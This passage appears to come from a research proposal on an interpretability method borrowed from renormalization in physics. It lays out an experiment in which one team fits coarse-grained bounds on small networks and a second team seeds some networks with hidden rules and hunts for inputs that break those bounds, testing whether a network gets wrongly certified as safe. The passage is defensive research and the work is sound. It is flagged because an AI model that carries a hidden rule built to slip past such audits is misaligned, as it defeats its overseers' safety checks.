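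A first experiment could use a small network trained on such data. The researchers would choose the scale, the coarse-graining rule, the observable and the tolerance ε in advance. They would fit the theory at two levels of detail and use it to predict the effective interactions and leftover noise at a third. Clustering makes no such prediction, so a correct prediction would be evidence that the method is renormalization.

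A second team would then try to break the bound by searching for unusual inputs, and for changes within the discarded directions, that move the observable by more than ε. Some of the networks would contain a rare hidden rule unknown to the first team. The method would succeed if the bound held on ordinary networks, was tight enough to be useful, and did not lead the first team to certify a network as safe when the hidden rule could break the bound. The method would also have to do better than principal components and SAEs that keep the same number of features. If those simpler methods gave equally tight bounds, the ideas from physics would have added little, even if every guarantee held.
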